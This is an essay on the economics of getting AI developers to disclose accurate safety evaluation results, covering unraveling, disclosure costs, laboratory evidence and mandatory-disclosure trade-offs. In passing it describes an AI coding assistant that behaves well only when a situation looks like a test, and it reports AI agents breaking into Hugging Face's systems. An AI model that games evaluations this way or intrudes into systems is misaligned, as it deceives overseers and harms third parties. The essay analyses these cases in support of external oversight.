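# How AI developers can be induced to share accurate safety evaluation results with outside evaluators

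## What developers and evaluators each know and want

A safety evaluation tests what harmful things an AI model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might check whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it breaks into computers without authorization. The companies that develop the models run many of these tests themselves. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that runs such tests or reviews the developer's own evidence. One example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Commercial firms also do this work, and the British and American governments both have institutes that test models before release.

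Customers, regulators, insurers and the public act on safety evaluation results. Getting accurate results to them is hard because the developer and the evaluator each have information that nobody else has, and each can lose something by sharing it.

As of late 2026, external evaluation is mostly voluntary and its rules are unsettled. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other groups in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

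### Who knows what

The developer knows the most. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) has a table of what developers could report to governments and outside experts, which also shows what developers know that others don't. It covers how the company trained a model, its test results from before and after release, incidents that did serious harm, near misses, and failures of the company's own safety procedures.

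Some of this concerns models that the public can't use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that tests of the public product will miss a dangerous system that a developer may run only inside the company or offer, with fewer guardrails, to selected customers. Outsiders sometimes do get access to internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR's staff access to their most capable ones.

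Although developers know the most about their own systems, Brundage and colleagues doubt that they can fully understand the risks, partly because close-knit teams talk themselves out of their concerns. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for bringing in outside testers. So a developer may have a good result, a bad result or no result, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

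Evaluators also have private knowledge. They know their test items, which they have to keep secret because a developer could train a model on them. They also know how skilled their testers are and how hard those testers tried to draw out the model's abilities with prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. This effort matters because weak elicitation can miss dangerous abilities and produce the same result as testing a safe model.

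One investigation shows how much of this a reader has to take on trust. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Readers know that AI agents did this work only because the investigators disclosed it.

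Time on site gives outsiders a crude measure of an evaluator's effort. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. But time on site is a poor measure of skill. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If METR's staff find the measurement hard, a customer reading a summary has little hope of judging whether an evaluator did it well.

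Customers, regulators and insurers know the least about the model, but they know what they'd use it for, what a failure would cost them, and how much they'd pay to avoid one. Most of what they have heard about the risks came from the AI companies, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

A good safety result is worth money to a developer if outsiders believe it. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass rigorous audits to have an advantage in winning contracts, particularly with governments and regulated industries, and to get insurance more easily. An audit can also serve as evidence in court and reveal a flaw before it causes an expensive incident. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, add that a reputation for safety probably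 helps attract customers and talented staff.

A bad evaluation result can delay a release, drive away customers and give plaintiffs something to cite. Pressure over release dates also affects testing. Brundage and colleagues describe companies pushing safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but company lawyers who read them will reconsider how many incidents to record and who can see the records.

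Evaluators could also learn secrets about how a developer trains its models, so even a company with an excellent safety record may turn them away. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. Delaney and colleagues observe that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it can help competitors.

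Developers can defend secrecy as being in the public interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but they cover much of what an outsider would need to judge the risk, so nobody outside can check how much the developer withholds out of prudence rather than convenience.

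Evaluators want fees, a good reputation and future access. Concern for reputation mostly encourages accuracy, because an evaluator loses credibility if disasters keep following its clean reports. It can also encourage exaggeration, because alarming findings get more attention than dull ones. Fees are becoming large. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation, but acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding it. An evaluator paid by the company it reviews has an incentive to soften its findings.

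Access may matter more than money, because a nonprofit that takes no fee still needs the developer to let it back in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood described a similar pressure in their work on the Hugging Face break-in. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. There is good reason to believe them, because evaluators gain nothing by admitting this. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show that they got anything wrong.

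### Four things that have to go right

Sharing accurate results takes at least four steps: somebody has to run the test, run it well, report the result truthfully, and let others see it. Any one of these steps can fail even if the other three succeed.

The simplest failure is that nobody runs the test. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to the new version. The updated model then has no test results for the company to misreport.

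A badly run test is harder to spot. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode during the test. A laboratory could report its reading honestly and still be wrong about the car's emissions on the road. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and others, including smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks and HP printers that accepted other makers' ink during testing but rejected it after a later firmware update.

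They also give a numerical example in which an AI coding assistant has an even chance of being bad, and a bad one puts a security hole in 1% of its work. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds no holes. A bad assistant would pass them all with probability 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so the probability that this assistant is bad falls below 1 in 20,000. That is very reassuring if the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. But if a bad assistant writes clean code whenever the situation looks like a test, it passes every time, just as a good one does, and the probability that this one is bad stays at 50%.

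An evaluator can also soften a finding in the report while keeping the wording defensible. If a model helped with a dangerous task in 9 of 100 attempts, for example, the evaluator could write that it "generally refused". Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding, so it's difficult to say how often this happens.

Finally, a developer may withhold parts of a report from the public even when the test is good and the report is truthful. When METR published a review in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions. He also wrote that the company had "redacted a lot", and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and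 could show other companies how to go faster. Even if he is right, readers have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust.

### Some terms from economics

In economics, a party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. A developer's outside option might be to release its model without external review, and an evaluator's might be to test the public version with the same access as any other user.

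The participation constraint is the requirement that each party expects to be at least as well off inside a scheme as outside it. A nurse who earns $40 an hour will turn down a hospital's offer of $38 for the same work. Developers will likewise stay out of a voluntary evaluation scheme if they expect its requirements to leave them worse off, however good its tests are.

An information rent is the gain a party makes, or must be paid, because it knows something the other side does not. Suppose a plumber would fix an easy leak for $100 and a hard one for $300, and only he can tell which kind you have. If you need it fixed either way and can make only one offer, you have to offer $300. If the leak is easy, he gets $200 more than he would have accepted, because he knew which kind it was and you didn't.

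A scheme is incentive compatible if each party does best for itself by reporting truthfully. Suppose a family sells a piano by sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Your best bid is what the piano is worth to you. Bidding less doesn't lower the price you pay if you win, and you might lose a piano you'd have been glad to buy. Bidding more risks winning the piano for more than it's worth to you.

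Verifiable evidence is information that a party can withhold but can't fake. For example, a job applicant can withhold her university transcript, but she can't easily forge one that the university will confirm. If she just tells the employer that she got excellent grades, that is only an assertion, because she could say it whatever her grades were.

### Why a developer's word is not enough

A simple model shows how little a developer can achieve by merely asserting that it is safe. In the model, the developer has a safety score between 0 (as dangerous as possible) and 1 (perfectly safe), and every score is equally likely at first. Outsiders can't see the score, so they reward the developer, through sales, permissions and goodwill, according to the score they expect. The model sets the reward equal to that expected score. With no other information, outsiders expect 0.5, so the developer gets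 0.5. Only the developer can know the true score, and only if it has run the test. Real safety doesn't fit on one scale and real tests have errors, but the incentives are easier to see without those complications.

Now suppose the developer announces its score without proof, which economists call cheap talk. If outsiders believed the announcement, every developer would announce a score of 1 and receive a reward of 1, even one whose true score was 0.2. Changing the wording doesn't help. If one statement led outsiders to expect 0.7 and another led them to expect 0.4, every developer, safe or dangerous, would make the first, because the reward depends only on what outsiders expect. Any statements developers do make must therefore leave outsiders with the same expectation, which can only be the 0.5 they started with.

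The careful developer loses the most, because it gets a score of 0.5 when its true score is 0.8. A developer with a true score of 0.2 also gets 0.5, which is 0.3 more than it deserves. If raising the true score costs money, neither developer has a commercial reason to spend it. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in the real market, where responsible developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones spend less and make similar claims.

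The result is this extreme because the model assumes a total conflict of interest. Unverified claims are informative when interests overlap. For example, a developer that wants help closing a security hole has good reason to describe it accurately. Claims are also somewhat informative when a lie is likely to be discovered later and hurt the developer. Without either condition, only verifiable evidence is informative. A developer that can prove its 0.8 receives 0.8, and once outsiders know that such proof is possible, they start to draw inferences from a developer's silence. This is the first step in the reasoning that economists call unraveling.

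## When silence about results is read as bad news

Unraveling is the argument that everyone with verifiable evidence will disclose it, except those with the worst evidence, because outsiders read silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. If the argument held for AI, governments wouldn't have to force developers to publish their safety results, only make sure that any published results were true.

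### Unraveling with five possible scores

Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (safest), and every score is equally likely. Every developer has run the test and can either publish its true score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. As before, outsiders reward each developer according to the score they expect it to have.

If developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and nobody publishes, outsiders expect the average score, so they rate every developer 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 can do better by publishing, so they publish. The silent developers now have a 1, 2 or 3, and outsiders rate them 2. A developer with a 3 had nothing to gain from publishing before, but now it would be rated 3 instead of 2, so it publishes too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which outsiders rate 1.5, so the 2s publish. Only the 1s are left, and they are rated 1 whether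 they publish or not.

Full disclosure is the only stable outcome. If developers with different scores all stayed silent, outsiders would assume each had the group's average score. The highest-scoring developer would be above that average, so it would gain by publishing. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) uses this argument to prove that full disclosure is the only possible outcome even when quality can take any value in a range.

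The argument depends on four assumptions: developers can't fake the evidence, publishing it is no burden, outsiders know it exists, and outsiders are skeptical enough to assume the worst when a developer stays silent. If developers can fake the evidence, their reports are cheap talk again. The other three assumptions can fail even when every published result is true.

### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

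The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops when outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result, because a developer with a bad result can pretend it has no result.

To see how much developers would hide, go back to scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that a developer has a result. A developer with a result publishes it if it is above some threshold t and otherwise stays silent. The silent group then contains two kinds of developer. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their average score is 1/2. A share p × t have a result below t, and their average score is t/2. So outsiders who see silence expect a score of

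[(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t]

A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this expected score has to equal t. Multiplying out gives p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If half of developers have a result (p = 0.5), the threshold is 0.41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 have no result, and their true scores average 0.5. Of the 500 with a result, about 207 have scores below 0.41 and stay silent, and their scores average about 0.21. The 707 silent developers together average 0.41, so outsiders assign each of them that score. A developer with a true score of 0.1 therefore gets 0.41 by staying silent.

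If 90% of developers have a result, the threshold falls to 0.24, and at 99% it falls to 0.09. Silence becomes more suspicious because fewer developers have an innocent reason for it. The share of silent developers who are hiding a result rises from about 29% when half of all developers have one to about 68% when 90% do.

This is why proof that a developer ran a test increases disclosure, even if the proof reveals nothing about the result. Such proof could come from a public register of tests or from an evaluator's confirmation that it finished one. Once outsiders are certain that a result exists, p is 1, the threshold is 0, and unraveling is complete. OpenAI's November announcement of its agreements with METR and three other groups gave readers a weak version of this proof, because they can now ask what happened if no report appears. The announcement would be worth less if an evaluator could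 withdraw without telling anyone. All of this assumes that developers don't respond by running fewer tests.

Three years before Dye, Golding, then a staff economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, worked out an equivalent threshold for companies whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He pointed out that a false claim of ignorance is harder to catch than a false claim of quality, since a company can always say it never ran the test.

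Golding also asked whether a reputation for openness could solve the problem. In the example with p = 0.5, a developer that always publishes loses 0.043 on average, because it reveals bad scores that others would hide. If outsiders trust it, they rate it 0.5 instead of 0.41 when it says it has no result, and this gains it 0.043 on average, which offsets the loss. But a trusted developer with a score of 0.1 could then claim to have no result and be rated 0.5. Outsiders could catch it only by noticing, over many products, that it makes this claim too often. Golding doubted that reputation would bring out all the information unless contracts covered many periods. If an AI company releases only a few major models a year, outsiders have few cases in which to look for such a pattern.

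### When publishing is costly

Even if everyone knows that a result exists, publishing it may harm the developer. For example, a detailed safety report can expose how a company trains its models. Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, analyzed this kind of harm in 1983.

Suppose every developer has a result, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing costs c. If everyone below a threshold t stays silent, outsiders value a silent developer at t/2, the average score in that group. A developer at the threshold gets t − c by publishing, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent. With a cost of 0.25, half of all developers stay silent, and at 0.5 nobody publishes. Silence is still bad news, but not as bad as a score of zero.

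A developer has less to lose by sharing results if an outsider reads the confidential evidence and publishes only a conclusion. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls this "evidence-laundering" in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. Under this arrangement, readers have to trust a conclusion whose basis they can't see.

In Verrecchia's model, outsiders know what disclosure costs, but in practice a developer knows much better than outsiders which details would help a competitor. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) allows for this by giving each company its own cost, which outsiders can't observe. The company publishes if its value minus that cost is at least what it would get by staying silent.

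The older models are special cases of this one. If the cost is zero for every company, the result is unraveling. If it is positive and the same for every company, the model is Verrecchia's. In Dye's model, the cost is zero for companies that have a result and infinite for those that don't, because they have nothing to publish.

When outsiders can't see how much a developer would lose by publishing its results, they can't assume that every silent developer is unsafe. A very safe developer may stay silent to protect valuable secrets, and a less safe one may publish an embarrassing result because it has little to protect.

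Bertomeu and colleagues also show that a cost of disclosure doesn't always stop unraveling, contrary to common belief. If extremely bad outcomes are likely enough, outsiders judge silent companies so harshly that companies disclose despite the cost. This could matter for AI, but only with outsiders who take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously. A customer who fears nothing worse than a chatbot that works poorly won't judge a silent company that harshly.

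They tested the model on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to publish an earnings forecast. If every company faced the same cost, none would publish a forecast below a certain cutoff, yet companies published plenty of bad news. Good news made a forecast only a little more likely. According to the fitted model, the chance of having published a forecast was 38% for a company whose earnings turned out one standard deviation better than analysts expected, and 30% for a company whose earnings turned out one standard deviation worse.

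The estimated costs of disclosure vary so widely that they are negative for about a third of companies, meaning that publishing itself benefits these companies and they may publish even fairly bad news. These estimates assume that a company's cost is unrelated to its news, and when the economists drop that assumption, the data are no longer enough to determine the costs. Earnings also become public eventually, whereas a hidden safety result may never come out. Still, silence seems to have been a weak sign of bad news even to investors, who study companies for a living.

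### Do people think the worst of silence?

The remaining assumption is that outsiders notice when a developer is silent and work out why. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory game almost the same as the five-score example.

They recruited 324 people, mostly undergraduates, to play 45 rounds each of a game at Harvard Business School. In every round the computer paired players at random and showed one player in each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or skip. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, while senders earned more the higher the guess was. Everyone knew these rules, and knew that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen to skip.

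In theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when a sender reports nothing. According to the 2018 revision of Jin and colleagues' working paper, senders reported more than 90% of their 4s and 5s and more than 80% of their 3s, but only 44.5% of their 2s and 11% of their 1s.

When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed higher than the average number that senders had withheld. That average is a fairer benchmark than 1, because some silent senders had a 2 or a 3. The economists ran three versions of the game. In two of them, players got no feedback after each round, and in the third they saw the true number and the guess.

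| Version of the game | Share of 2s reported | Average withheld number | Average guess after silence | Withheld number, last 15 rounds | Guess, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 42% | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 43% | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 50% | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high, and their guesses were still quite inaccurate in the last 15 rounds. With feedback after every round, the error almost disappeared by the end, and senders gradually reported more of their 2s.

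When the economists asked senders what receivers guessed after a skip, their answers were close to the truth on average. Hiding a 2 made sense, because receivers guessed about 2.25 when a sender skipped. Yet many of the same people were not suspicious enough of skips when it was their turn to guess. Raising the stakes tenfold for one final guess didn't make receivers significantly more accurate.

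In the revised study, showing players how often senders in their session reported each number also made no significant difference to guesses, although the three economists had suggested doing this in an earlier VoxEU article and said that it helped. Guesses improved when players repeatedly found out that they themselves had guessed too high.

That is a problem for AI safety, where this kind of feedback hardly exists. A customer who gives a silent developer the benefit of the doubt may never learn what the developer knew, or may learn of a dangerous result only months or years later.

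This result may not carry over to insurers and regulators, who have more at stake than undergraduates playing for about $27 and can employ specialists. Unraveling did occur in an older experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, in which buyers bid against each other for items of undisclosed quality, so competition among buyers may help.

But evidence from real markets mostly suggests otherwise. Jin and colleagues note that many restaurants posted their hygiene grades only once they had to, and that many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well. They also cite research finding that film studios tend to keep weaker films from critics until release, and that audiences didn't fully realize that films withheld this way are generally worse.

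### How an evaluator should score silence

If the public won't assume the worst about a developer that withholds its results, an evaluator could give that developer a bad score. Shlegeris describes a dilemma in how to set such scores. Marking developers down for withholding information gives them a reason to share it, but then readers can't take the scores at face value. If the evaluator publishes its best guess instead, any developer doing worse than the evaluator would guess is better off saying nothing.

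The conflict is sharp in the example with p = 0.5. Suppose customers follow the evaluator's rating. If the evaluator gives silent developers its best guess, 0.41, the rating is right on average, but 41% of the developers with a result hide it. If it gives them 0, everyone with a result publishes. The only silent developers left are those without a result, and their true scores average 0.5, so the evaluator's rating of them is too low by half the scale on average.

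Customers may also realize that a silent developer's score of 0 is a penalty and not an estimate. If they do, they will form their own view of silent developers, and developers will again benefit from hiding bad results. The penalty works best when something depends directly on the published score, such as a government rule that bars low-scoring developers from contracts.

In April 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website he ran alone and without funding. He listed actions that AI developers could take to improve safety and scored the developers on them (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*, 2024). According to Shlegeris, the site at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, then said they found the site less credible or less useful.

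Google knew a lot about its own security, so it is unlikely to have stayed silent because it had no result to report. It more likely stayed silent because a detailed description of a company's defenses helps attackers, and a company with excellent security could do the same. Nobody outside could check whether the low score was wrong, but it hurt the site's standing with the people best placed to judge. Shlegeris worries about this effect, because a developer can tell its staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. He still thinks that assessments which assume the worst may be workable and are plausibly worth trying.

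The conflict shrinks when outsiders can establish that a result exists. At p = 0.99, the best guess about a silent developer is only 0.09, so an accurate rating is nearly as harsh as a punitive one. An evaluator that can confirm which tests a developer has run therefore has less need to choose between the two. This doesn't solve the problem with the Google rating, where the obstacle was the cost of disclosure.

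Another reply is to publish a best estimate of how safe the developer is, along with a separate score for how open it has been. The estimate can then be honest, because the second score rewards openness. Parts of this already exist. The July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch has a separate row for sharing information about risks, in which Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0%. The *Google Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index by the Stanford research center CRFM, scores disclosure item by item. It lists some training data as "Not disclosed" and notes that the developer gave a reason.

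By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives each company an overall letter grade. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's reviewers used public material and a survey that only five of the eight companies had answered. Someone who sees a D can't easily tell how much of it reflects bad practice and how much reflects missing information.

How well two figures would work depends on whether anyone cares about the openness score. In the example with p = 0.5, suppose a good openness score is worth 0.1 to a developer in sales or goodwill. The threshold for publishing then falls from 0.41 to 0.32, and the safety estimates stay accurate. But to get every developer with a result to publish, the openness score would have to be worth 0.5, as much as moving from the middle of the safety scale to the top. Customers are unlikely to value openness that highly on their own. A regulator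 or a large buyer could make the score worth that much by refusing to deal with developers whose score is too low.

There is also the practical problem that people like a single number. When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing. That is probably true, but a journalist who averages the two figures into one ranking recreates the dilemma.

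Comparing developers can also make them less willing to share. Shlegeris argues that rankings are useful for putting pressure on companies, but a company then has more to lose by giving an evaluator private information. He classes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as deliberately very hard to use for comparisons, since it avoids attributing some findings to particular companies. This protects a company that reveals something unflattering, but it also prevents readers from treating any one company's silence as bad news, which removes the pressure that drives unraveling.

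A developer could raise its openness score by publishing hundreds of harmless details and leaving out the one test that went badly, so the evaluator should decide in advance which results count and give the important ones the most weight. The evaluator should also give no credit when a developer says it hasn't run a test. Otherwise a developer with a bad result could protect its score by claiming it never ran the test.

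## Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A law that requires developers to publish all their safety test results, including bad ones they might otherwise hide, may lead them to test less, because no law can make them publish results they don't have.

### What a test is worth with and without a duty

In the earlier model, safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and outsiders reward each developer according to the score they expect it to have. If a test reveals the score exactly and the law makes every developer that tests disclose its result, outsiders know that a silent developer hasn't tested. They expect its score to be average, so it gets 0.5. A developer that tests might get 0.9 or 0.1, but on average it gets 0.5 too. If it has no other use for the result, it gains nothing on average by testing, so any cost is enough to deter it.

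Without the duty, a developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Let s be the reward for silence. A developer that doesn't test gets s. A developer that tests gets its true score if that is above s, and otherwise gets s by staying silent. Averaged over all possible scores, this comes to (1 + s²)/2, so the gain from testing is

(1 + s²)/2 − s = (1 − s)²/2

When half of developers have a result, s is 0.41, and a test is worth about 0.17 to a developer that is free to hide what it finds.

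Golding derived the same formula and used it to work out who would test if every company faced the same cost. If nobody tests, a company that stays silent earns 0.5 and a test is worth 0.125. If everybody tests, a silent company earns 0 and a test is worth 0.5. So everyone tests when the cost is below 0.125, and nobody does when it is above 0.5. At a cost in between, such as 0.3, a company won't test if its competitors don't, but it will if they do, because its silence would then look bad.

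Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, which they called paradoxical. In their model, testing is free, so sellers with no duty to disclose always test. Buyers know this and take silence as a sign of a bad result, which leads sellers to disclose every result, a process called unraveling. With a duty, a seller can skip the test, and buyers will treat its product as average.

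A public register of tests creates the same problem. Like a legal duty to disclose, it reveals bad results, but it also shows outsiders which developers haven't tested. Outsiders rate those developers at 0.5, so a developer again gains nothing on average by testing.

Less testing isn't necessarily a loss, though. In this simple model, tests only shift rewards from worse developers to better ones. If everyone pays 0.3 for a test, the average developer ends up with 0.2 instead of 0.5, and no model is any safer. Golding concluded that companies often test more than is good for society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, likewise found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and he favored making sellers disclose. Whether a duty to disclose does harm therefore depends on what benefits the tests it discourages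 would have had.

### When customers can use the results

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies tests that help customers decide what to buy. In its model, each company makes a different product, can pay to learn how much harm the product causes, and sets its own price.

For example, suppose a product costs nothing to make, and customers value it at anywhere from $0 to $10. It does either no harm or $4 of harm to each buyer, with equal probability. Customers buy if the product is worth more to them than the price plus the harm they expect.

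| What customers believe | Best price | Share who buy | Earnings per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | $5 | 50% | $2.50 |
| $4 of harm | $3 | 30% | $0.90 |
| Untested, so $2 of harm on average | $4 | 40% | $1.60 |

Under a duty to disclose, a company that tests earns $2.50 or $0.90, depending on the result, for an average of $1.70. That is 10 cents more than it earns without testing, because it can adjust its price to what it learns. So the duty leaves some reason to test here, although it left none in the score model. Without the duty, a company that finds its product harmful can stay silent and earn about $1.60 if few others test. Testing then earns an average of $2.05, which is 45 cents more than not testing.

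Now suppose the test costs 12 cents per potential customer. No company tests under the duty, but all of them test without it, and customers work out that a silent company has a harmful product. Counting the gains to both customers and companies, society is better off without the duty by 3 cents per potential customer. If the test costs 30 cents, all companies still test without the duty, but they spend more than the information is worth, and society is worse off without the duty by 15 cents per potential customer.

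Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, but they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which. Voluntary disclosure brings out more good news because more companies test. But customers don't hear the bad news, and they are too suspicious of companies that are silent because they haven't tested.

In the working-paper version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) trace the apparent contradiction with Shavell's earlier conclusion to one assumption. In the 1994 model, sellers capture the whole benefit of what they learn, so a duty to disclose leaves them with the right incentive to test. In the later model, they usually capture only part of it, or half if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Sellers under a duty to disclose then test too little, and the freedom to hide bad results works like a crude subsidy for testing.

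In both models, the buyer suffers the harm. But if an AI system helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. Customers may pay little extra to prevent that harm, so the developer captures a smaller share of a test's value than a drug or car company would. Relying on the developer's own incentives to test is therefore risky, whether or not the law requires disclosure.

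### When the developer can repair the model

A developer can also use a bad result to fix its model. Suppose a test shows what is wrong with any model scoring below 0.5, and a repair costs 0.1 and adds 0.3 to the score. Under a duty to disclose, half of the developers that test will find a fault, and each will gain a net 0.2 by repairing it. The test is therefore worth 0.1 on average, so a developer will pay 0.05 for it even though it has to publish the result.

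A duty can also lead to more repairs. Suppose the test costs 0.05 for half of developers and is impossible for the other half, and outsiders can't tell which half a developer belongs to. Developers that can test do so with or without a duty. Without a duty, a developer that stays silent earns 0.43. One that finds a score of 0.1 could repair its model and publish a score of 0.4, but it would have only 0.3 left after paying for the repair. It therefore stays silent and leaves the fault in place, as does every developer that finds a score below about 0.23. Under a duty, these developers can't hide their scores, so they all repair their models.

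If the test costs 0.15 instead, a duty to disclose does worse than letting developers hide bad results. When they can hide bad results, the test is worth about 0.20 to the developers that are able to run it, so they run it. Under a duty it is worth only 0.1 to them, so nobody tests and nobody repairs anything. A duty therefore works best for cheap tests that lead to worthwhile repairs.

### When developers already suspect the answer

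The analysis so far has assumed that developers know nothing about their own models before testing. In practice, they learn something from training and everyday use. Suppose each developer knows whether its score is in the upper or lower half, and a test costs 0.05. Under a duty to disclose, developers in the upper half test to show that they are not in the lower half. Outsiders therefore infer that an untested model is in the lower half and assign it that half's average score, 0.25. Developers in the lower half would also get 0.25 on average by testing, so they don't test. Without the duty they would, because being able to publish a score near 0.5 and hide one near 0 is worth at least 0.06 to them, which is more than the test costs.

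The duty therefore stops only the developers with the more dangerous models from testing. Outsiders learn that these models are below average, but can't tell a model at 0.45 from one at 0.05. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that private knowledge of this kind undermines Shavell's 1994 result. If owners know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome.

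### How liability changes the result

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so disclosure doesn't affect what they will pay. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect.

Companies still have a reason to test because they now pay for the harm. In the earlier example, a company that finds no harm charges $5, and a company that finds $4 of harm charges $7 to cover its payouts. Earnings are the same as in the table, so testing is worth 10 cents with or without a duty. The higher price also discourages people from buying the harmful product, even if they never hear about the test.

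Polinsky and Shavell add that customers can sometimes prevent harm themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals. A company that has to pay for injuries then wants to publish even unfavorable findings about its product, so that customers take care. Likewise, an AI developer liable for damage done by its agents would want to warn customers not to leave the agents unsupervised.

All of this depends on victims receiving full compensation. A developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and victims may be unable to prove which model was responsible. Strict liability is therefore a more convincing solution for a faulty coding assistant than for a model that helps start an epidemic.

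Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the right standard and that companies meet it. Companies then never pay, customers bear the remaining harm, and the choice between the two disclosure rules is the same as with no liability.

That assumption is generous for AI, since nobody has settled how much care a developer owes. If a developer finds a danger and releases the model anyway, its test results are strong evidence for a plaintiff. It can avoid creating that evidence by not testing, though a court might decide that failing to test was itself careless. Golding noted in 1982 that a liability rule could discourage testing, but he didn't include one in his model.

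### Signs of the problem in practice

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that if sharing information can trigger a duty to report it to regulators, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". This is partly lobbying, because the members would benefit from lighter duties, but the economics supports the warning. It is also only about sharing, and a company could share less while testing just as much.

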